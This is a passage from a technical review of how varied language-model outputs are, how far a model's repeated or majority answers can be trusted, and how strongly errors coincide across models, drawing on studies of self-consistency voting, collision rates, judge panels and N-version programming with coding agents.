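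One cause of the repetition seems to be the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. In this stage, they reward answers that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters prefer familiar text. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. If several answers to a request are equally good, the paper shows that the trained model's probability for answer $y$ is proportional to

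$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before this training, $\alpha$ is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If one joke was twice as likely as another before training, it is four times as likely when $\gamma$ is 2 and 32 times as likely when $\gamma$ is 5, even though neither joke is better.

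### Asking for more variety

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for five responses and the probability of each. They call this Verbalized Sampling and tested it on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, it made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, by a measure based on embeddings. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these average results:

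| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. A follow-up, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found little or no benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% of the valid ones when the prompt only asked for all of them, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking only for a list is therefore a reasonable first step.

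The probabilities a model states for its answers can reflect how common each answer is, so they are not a reliable measure of whether an answer is right. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. For a request like that, a rare answer may suit the user better than a common one.

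Rewording the request can also help, but the effect is easy to overstate. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings on 12 topics. One of the rewordings told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. However, the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Some of the measured variety may therefore come from different wording rather than different ideas.

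Someone choosing a name or a research topic may want to see far more than five options. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* calls this a "search quest" and says that existing methods start repeating themselves long before these users are ready to choose. It proposes a different way of generating text to keep new ideas coming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) and *PRISM* (2026) instead train models to produce different kinds of answers on demand.

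### Reading many answers at once

A larger and more varied set of answers is useful only if someone can read it. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight people who worked with language models, all of whom inspected outputs by hand. Many pasted the outputs into spreadsheets, and one start-up founder had printed out a thousand of them.

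The researchers built an interface that shows the full text of all responses in a grid. It can highlight identical phrases, words unique to one response, or sentences with similar wording and positions. Another view puts matching sentences from different responses directly below one another and greys out repeated words.

A study of 24 graduate students compared this interface with a plain list. The students first chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The new interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result, and some found nine emails at once overwhelming. They then looked for differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more with the new interface but also took longer, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8. The interface seems to help when there is too much text to read in full. The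 study did not test whether it helps people choose better solutions.

Gero and colleagues also ran eight case studies in which people brought their own work. One person rewriting an outline picked the best version of each sentence from different responses and called this "shopping cart" mode. Another looked through up to 50 business ideas for common themes, then examined a subset for the most innovative ones. A participant working on trademark law couldn't imagine looking at more than 20 responses.

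A journalist found that her prompt failed once in 50 responses, which mattered because she planned to build it into a web application. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 8% with four responses and 64% with 50. Reading many responses can therefore reveal rare problems as well as new ideas.

### When the answers reveal an unclear question

Glassman and colleagues describe a search for the recommended daily dose of folate in pregnancy. Google showed extracts from two pages, one giving a dose ten times the other. The searcher opened both pages and found that the higher dose was for pregnancies at increased risk of a neural tube defect. The extracts covered different cases, and she had not known that she needed to specify which one she was asking about.

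Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, use disagreement to detect unclear programming requests automatically. For example, a request to "sort a list" doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Their system handles a request in four steps:

1. It generates a large number of test inputs.
2. It samples several programs and runs them all on those inputs.
3. If the outputs differ, a model compares the programs and writes questions about what the user wants.
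4. The system adds the user's answers to the request and generates a new program.

This resembles TiCoder's search for a test that separates candidates, but here the user's answer changes the request instead of eliminating programs.

On a benchmark of 427 Python tasks, the system flagged 140 as ambiguous. When ten people answered its questions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. This probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the participants could see the tests that defined a correct program. When a model with the same access answered instead, the rate was 78.7%. A rival system that asked questions about every request reached 73.8%, which suggests that it is better to ask only when a request seems ambiguous.

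Comparing outputs doesn't prove whether a request is ambiguous. Outputs may differ on a clear request because the model makes mistakes. A model may also choose the same interpretation of an ambiguous request every time, and an ambiguous specification can cause the same fault in separately written programs. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, found that independent samples did not recover the different meanings of ambiguous requests.

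One of their examples is a database request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list each interpretation with its own answer. On ambiguous database questions, it found every valid interpretation 74% of the time, compared with 18% for the much larger Qwen3 235B, which they only prompted to do the same. The trained model also listed unnecessary interpretations. On clear questions about a text, only 41% of its answers matched the correct one.

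A list of this kind works well when there are only a few interpretations and each answer is short, since the user can recognise the one she meant. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may be better when there are more than about five interpretations. Asking first also makes sense when each candidate takes a long time to produce, such as a patch that would take an agent an hour.

In either case, the user should settle what the request means before comparing the quality of the answers. If she simply picks the shorter of two database queries, she may accidentally decide which films the budget applies to. A clarifying question about the order of rounding would have helped with the invoice bug too, though the developer would have had to look up the answer in the tax rule.

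## Whether one model repeats its mistakes

Four patches may all round each invoice line because the law requires that rounding, or because the model makes the same mistake every time. How strongly their agreement suggests to the developer that they are correct depends on the collision rate $c$, the chance that two wrong answers match.

To measure it for one problem, Althoubi counts how many pairs of wrong samples match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the collision rate is

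$$c = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the developer asks in eight separate chats how many sessions will be open at once, and the correct answer is 600. Three chats give 600, two give 36,000, and the others give 60, 300 and 1,200. The five wrong answers form ten pairs, and only one pair matches, so the collision rate is 0.1. The correct answer wins the vote, with three votes to two for 36,000. Now suppose the model is still right in three of the eight chats, but four of the wrong answers are 36,000 and one is 1,200. Six of the ten pairs match, so the collision rate is 0.6, and 36,000 wins by four votes to three.

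Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, calculate how large this effect can be. In their hypothetical example, 8 of 20 stored answers to one question are correct, and nine of the 20 are drawn at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Anyone testing a model on their own problems therefore has reason to keep the wrong answers as well as the scores.

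### Reasoning makes mistakes more alike

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It is hard to tell how this affects collisions by comparing models that reason with models that don't, because they usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open-weight models whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

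Althoubi tested Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with four Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models. Each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 samples. The table gives Qwen3's collision rate, averaged over the problems on which it gave at least two wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Form of answer | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
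|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | Open | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | Open | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two sizes of one model family on five benchmarks. If reasoning made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because only two related models were tested and several of the individual differences are uncertain.

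The increase could have come from measuring a different set of problems. Qwen3 makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so its remaining mistakes may be on harder problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with reasoning and on 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The collision rate still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

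Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions match often even without reasoning. If the model chose evenly among the wrong options, two wrong answers would match a third of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a ninth of the time on MMLU-Pro. The actual rates were at least 0.59 on both, so the model must have strongly preferred some wrong options.

The formula for two matching samples shows what such rates could mean for a user. If a model is right 60% of the time and $c$ is 0.77, as for the 8B model with reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, two matching answers are right with probability

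$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2 \times 0.77} \approx 75\%$$

At $c = 0.1$ the result was 96%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because 60% is an assumed accuracy and 0.77 is an average over the problems that gave the model trouble, while the formula needs both values for the specific problem. Reasoning also makes the model right more often. If it raised accuracy on a problem from 50% to 60% while $c$ rose from 0.65 to 0.77, the chance that two matching answers are right would rise from 61% to 75%.

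Agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly less well when Qwen3 reasoned. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the 8B model's MATH-500 results, the right answer had higher agreement 92% of the time with reasoning and 95% without. On the other four benchmarks together, the figures were 81% and 87%. Althoubi also found that agreement worked less well with reasoning at 32B, but not in the comparison across all eight model configurations.

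### Why voting did not suffer overall

If reasoning makes mistakes more alike, voting should help reasoning models less, but it removed at least as large a share of their errors as of other models' errors. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight removed 25% of errors in both groups. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points for models that reasoned, compared with 3.5 for those that didn't, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct. On the other benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the errors of reasoning models and 9% of the errors of the others.

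This is because collisions between wrong answers matter only when some samples are right but they are in the minority. When at least half of the eight samples are right, the vote almost always is too, however the wrong samples are distributed. Althoubi found that voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right. When no sample is right, voting can't help.

Averaged over the ten comparisons, Qwen3 got fewer than half of its samples right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on. Reasoning made wrong answers harder to outvote but left far fewer problems where most samples were wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

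A direct test of the harm was inconclusive. On problems where fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote still chose the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

### Agreement in the GPT-4.1 models

A user who samples a model repeatedly can see how often its answers agree, but not its collision rate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness, using runs by 53 students in a graduate computer science course. The students tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on questions from GPQA-Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples each time they ran a question, for a total of 265,000.

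Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond in every matched pair, as the arithmetic implies, because AIME is not multiple-choice and wrong answers can vary more.

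The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the worst result. It reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA-Diamond runs. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those runs and in 52% of all its GPQA-Diamond runs, so accepting only answers with high agreement would have reduced the error rate by just four percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini did better when the students told it to reason step by step. Its most common answer was wrong in 42% of all runs but in 28% of those with high agreement.

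Many of these errors recurred across students, so they can't be explained by one student's prompt or sampling. On 28% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement, but no more than 30% of the samples were right. Some of these may not be real mistakes, since Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

Agreement on a multiple-choice question can also reflect the order of the options. Ding took 48 of the questions and sampled answers with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer text in all three orders on 56% of the questions, and mini on only 35%. Both models picked option D too rarely, whatever it contained. The drops in accuracy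 are imprecise because they come from only 48 questions, but shuffling the options between samples is easy and keeps a preference for a position from looking like agreement on an answer.

The audit's main weakness is that nobody recorded which model versions the students used or when. The students also wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. In May 2026 Ding therefore reran 48 questions on recorded versions, with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did, averaging 89% compared with 82%, and both were right on 48% of the questions. The rerun was too small to confirm that agreement predicts correctness less well for GPT-4.1 than for mini.

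### A preference for one wrong answer

Wrong samples could agree because a model tends to give one particular wrong answer to a question, even across independent samples, or because something about a particular run, such as the wording of the prompt, pushes all its samples towards the same answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the students' GPT-4.1 data to estimate how much of the agreement the model's tendency alone explains.

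For each run in which the most common answer was wrong, they used the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated runs of independent samples with those probabilities, kept the ones in which a wrong answer was the most common, and compared the agreement in them with the agreement in the real run.

The simulated agreement was 81% to 93% as high as the real agreement on GPQA-Diamond, and 59% to 78% as high on AIME. When the researchers spread the simulated wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it was only 34% to 55% as high. The model's preference for a particular wrong answer can therefore explain most of the wrong agreement without any other link between the samples.

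The researchers also tested five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with a single prompt. For these models, the preference explained nearly all of the wrong agreement on both benchmarks. The difference from GPT-4.1 may be due to the models or to the students' varied prompts, and the data aren't enough to tell which. A simulation that let the preference vary from run to run more than accounted for the remaining agreement on AIME, which is consistent with an effect of the prompts. The source of the preferences is also unknown.

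In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's top-scoring answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. A higher temperature would probably have produced fewer such cases.

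They compared Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common. As models grow, they make fewer mistakes overall, but users can detect a smaller share of them by looking for disagreement between answers.

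Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings, could detect these errors. Given a right and a wrong answer, it was higher for the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent, where guessing would score 50%. The low score follows largely from how self-consistent errors were defined. The researchers selected errors on which all samples agreed, so no right answer could show less disagreement.

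Their results for other detectors are more informative. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true, its score ranked the two answers correctly 53% to 75% of the time. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did so 75% to 86% of the time, or 69% to 79% when its training questions came from the other dataset. The activations can therefore contain some information about a model's repeated mistakes that its answers don't show, but most users can't read the activations.

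### When voting makes a problem worse

A model that favours a wrong answer to a problem may still occasionally give the right one, but voting removes that chance. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, using 64 samples per question from two small models not trained to reason at length. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

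Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. For example, suppose a model answers the question about open sessions correctly 70% of the time and picks the right order of rounding for the invoices 20% of the time. A single sample is right 45% of the time on average. A vote over many samples is almost always right about the sessions and almost always wrong about the invoices. Voting therefore gains about 30 points on the first problem and loses about 20 on the second, which raises the average to about 50%. If the model got a third problem right 5% of the time, voting would lower accuracy on two of the three problems but still raise the average, from about 32% to 33%.

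This is a good reason to vote despite Bahuguna's result. A user with many questions who can't tell which ones voting helps will get more of them right by voting. On most of the questions where voting does worse, a single sample would probably have been wrong too. Llama is also a weak example, since guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

Another point in favor of agreement is that the correlation was positive in all twelve of Ding's combinations and stayed positive after corrections for multiple tests. Agreement also saved computation in a simulation on the students' data, where a rule that stopped sampling once enough answers agreed used 60% fewer samples on average with no increase in errors.

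High agreement among a model's samples on a single hard question doesn't mean the developer can safely use the answer. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% on the other questions. Llama's most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time at that level of agreement, slightly less often than at lower levels.

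Bahuguna also used agreement to decide whether to take a larger vote. If at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed, Bahuguna accepted their answer, and otherwise took a vote over 64 samples. For both models, accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64. This is expected because when most of eight samples agree, a larger vote will usually choose the same answer. The rule reduced the number of samples by about a third, but it could not correct a mistake that the model made consistently.

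An earlier version of the paper explained such failures by saying that a model's confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that as a general explanation and says the failure of the agreement rule remains unexplained. Althoubi suggests that the concentration of errors explains it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured preferences for particular wrong answers, which fit Althoubi's explanation but describe the pattern more than its cause.

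### Giving confident samples more votes

If a model were less confident in its wrong samples, a vote could give them less weight. Wang and colleagues had already found that weighting votes by probability made practically no difference with PaLM. Althoubi tested six signals of confidence, including the probabilities of the model's tokens, the length of its reasoning and its use of words such as "maybe", along with a seventh method that combined all six. The tests covered eight model configurations and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations.

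None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only 5 reached the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so the weights rarely mattered. One signal, the probability of the final answer, was inconsistent in the 8B Qwen3 model, where a high value was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but of error with reasoning on.

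Bahuguna's measurements suggest why token probabilities help so little. In 12,672 new samples from Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter the model wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Among samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the typical ratio was at least 780 million to one. The reasoning before the letter apparently determines it, and the model gives its chosen letter about as high a probability in these samples as in the others.

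Across different questions, the model was extremely certain in 82% of its right samples and 76% of its wrong ones, so these probabilities contained some information about correctness. But voting means choosing among samples for the same question, and there the model was no more likely to be extremely certain when it was right than when it was wrong. The result comes from one small model, and Bahuguna could not complete a planned replication on a second.

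Althoubi tested only weighting, with eight samples per problem and models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) also discards the least confident samples before voting, keeping as few as 10%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried similar methods with 128 samples per question. They changed the results of majority voting only slightly, except when keeping 10% left very few votes. The experiments in *Deep Think with Confidence* drew 512 samples, so about 51 remained even after the strictest filtering. Filtering may therefore work with hundreds of samples, but a developer with four patches has too few to discard any.

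### Newer and stronger models

Most of these results come from small models or from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. Ding ran a small check on three newer Anthropic models, using 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. At the same level of agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 43%. As with GPT-4.1, the most consistent model was not the most accurate. However, Ding could not control the temperature, and the sample is too small to establish a difference between the models.

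Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) ran a larger test with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They took 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams, and changed each one in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. They made three variants of each kind and scored the consistency of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how consistency related to correctness in 23,170 observations.

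| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, so consistency was a useful signal. But 60% of the errors were among the consistent answers, because the models were consistent nearly 90% of the time. A company that accepted only consistent answers would have reduced its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, and the remaining errors would have been those that repeating the question was least likely to expose. In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

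This is a harder test than drawing several samples for an unchanged prompt, because a different wording might have led the model to a different answer. The closest the study came to ordinary resampling was repeating the question with different instructions for reasoning, and 122 of the 175 consistent errors were identical every time. The study covers only finance, and both companies have since released stronger models, which may repeat a larger or smaller share of their mistakes.

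If a model repeats a mistake, more of the same reasoning seldom corrects it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests to three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model). A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 samples had the right answer only 43% of the time, so in most of these cases even a perfect judge could not have found it there.

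They then had each model answer eight more times and replaced the original vote if enough of the new answers agreed on a different one. This changed few results with a threshold of five or six out of eight, and none with seven or eight. Running eight programs that the same model wrote to calculate the answer worked better. When at least six programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no right votes wrong. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 right votes wrong. The gain is modest, and a program can misread the problem in the same way as the written reasoning. But a different method sometimes reached the right answer when eight more attempts at the same kind of reasoning did not.

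## Whether different models make different mistakes

A developer who doubts a model's answer can ask another company's model instead of asking the first one again. If Codex rounds each invoice line and Claude does too, the developer may take this as independent confirmation. The agreement is good confirmation only if Claude was unlikely to make the same mistake as Codex. The two companies trained their models separately, but probably on much of the same public text, and both models were given the same bug report.

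### What correlation does to a vote

Correlation measures how far models' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if one model's being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong, and 1 if all models fail on exactly the same questions. Suppose $N$ models are each right with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two is $r$. Score each model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each score has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$. Averaging the scores adds up $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances and divides by $N^2$, which gives the formula in Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*:

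$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

Without correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as more models vote, so the share of models that are right stays close to $p$ on every question. With correlation, it never falls below $r\,p(1-p)$. The number of independent models that would give the same variance is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is 15/8, or about 1.9, for 15 models with $r = 0.5$. Even a hundred such models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

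*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses the correlation between models' errors but warns that it does not predict how accurate a vote will be. For example, a large group of models might vote on yes-or-no questions, with each model right 60% of the time. If every model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, the vote is right on 50% of the questions, which is worse than asking one model. If every model instead has a 75% chance on 80% of the questions and no chance on the rest, the vote is right on 80%. The correlation is 0.375 in both cases.

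*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that some errors remain however many equally accurate models vote. In its model of yes-or-no questions, each answer depends on a hidden normal variable, and these variables have a correlation of $\rho$ across models. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate of the vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

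With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it falls from 20% for one model to about 12% for an unlimited number.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. Voting should make failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently.

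In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program in Pascal without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and found that versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the team traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in geometric calculations.

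*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study combined five agent systems, including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, with 23 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts in total. As in 1986, a version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the main test, and 48 did.

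At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The researchers then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs.

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Never failed | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |

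The last row makes voting look more effective than it was. If two programs in a group are faultless, the majority answer is always correct, whatever the third program does. There were 27 faultless programs, and 10,296 groups included at least two of them, which accounts for most of the 11,844 clean groups. Of the other 7,000 groups, voting hid every failure in 1,548, or 22%.

Much of the drop in average failures comes from one program, which accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Its partners outvoted it on nearly all of them. Without that program, the average would be about 173 failures for single programs and 123 for votes of three. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 21 faulty programs, including the worst one, failed on the same 419 inputs, and two others both failed on another 10. Voting was very good at removing unusual failures, but it couldn't remove a mistake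 that two of the three programs had made.

### Hard and ambiguous specifications

The most common mistake mainly affected two of the program's 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 is enough. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems, so programs often failed in the same way even when the language or agent was different.

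The specification was clear on this point, and the agents got the geometry wrong. For two other conditions, the specification left open which of two ways of measuring an angle a program should use. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the methods can give different results very close to the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs used one method and the reference program used the other. Ron and colleagues counted the differences as failures, although the specification allowed both methods.

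Adding more programmers, human or AI, may not fix either problem, because they all work from the same text. If the developer's bug report doesn't mention the order of rounding, models from four companies may all assume the same order. Adding a sentence to the report that states the order would remove this shared cause of error.

None of the Codex programs that entered the main test failed, so any one of them would have done at least as well as a vote. But nobody could have known this from the 200 acceptance tests, because all 48 programs had passed them. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program per combination.

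### Shared mistakes across companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared features.

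A different brand doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers who compared them knew of no public statement connecting the two.

In a small check with newer models, Ding compared GPT-4.1's most common answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions. The expected figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters.

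| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus (p = 0.07). There were six questions that all four models got wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of these, in which case the models agreed because they were right. Errors in answer keys could also explain part of the high agreement between accurate models in larger studies, since they account for a larger share of a model's marked errors when it makes fewer real mistakes.

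Hossain and colleagues tested more recent models as judges, picking the better of two answers. The table gives results on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The mixed panel contains the five small open-weight models and all six leading models, including the three from Google.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
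| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among different Gemini models. The correlation between a small and a leading model was only 0.07, so a panel combining small and leading models was equivalent to nearly four independent judges. Yet its vote was less accurate than that of the three highly correlated models, because the small models were often wrong. Choosing models only for their low correlation may therefore make the vote less accurate.

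On 300 pairs about safety, GPT, Claude and Grok were individually right 71% of the time on average, but their vote was right only 68% of the time. Whenever two models were wrong about the same pair, they gave the same verdict, which is less likely when models write their own answers.

Other panels gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent models when judging how pairs of sentences relate. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and adding models beyond five gave almost no further improvement. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, a correlation of about 0.5.

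A user who wants a second opinion might look for a model that differs from the first in more than brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such differences in how 38 models write. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together. The program saves more space when the responses share patterns. The researchers then adjusted the score for how often each character occurred, so that it reflected the order of the characters.

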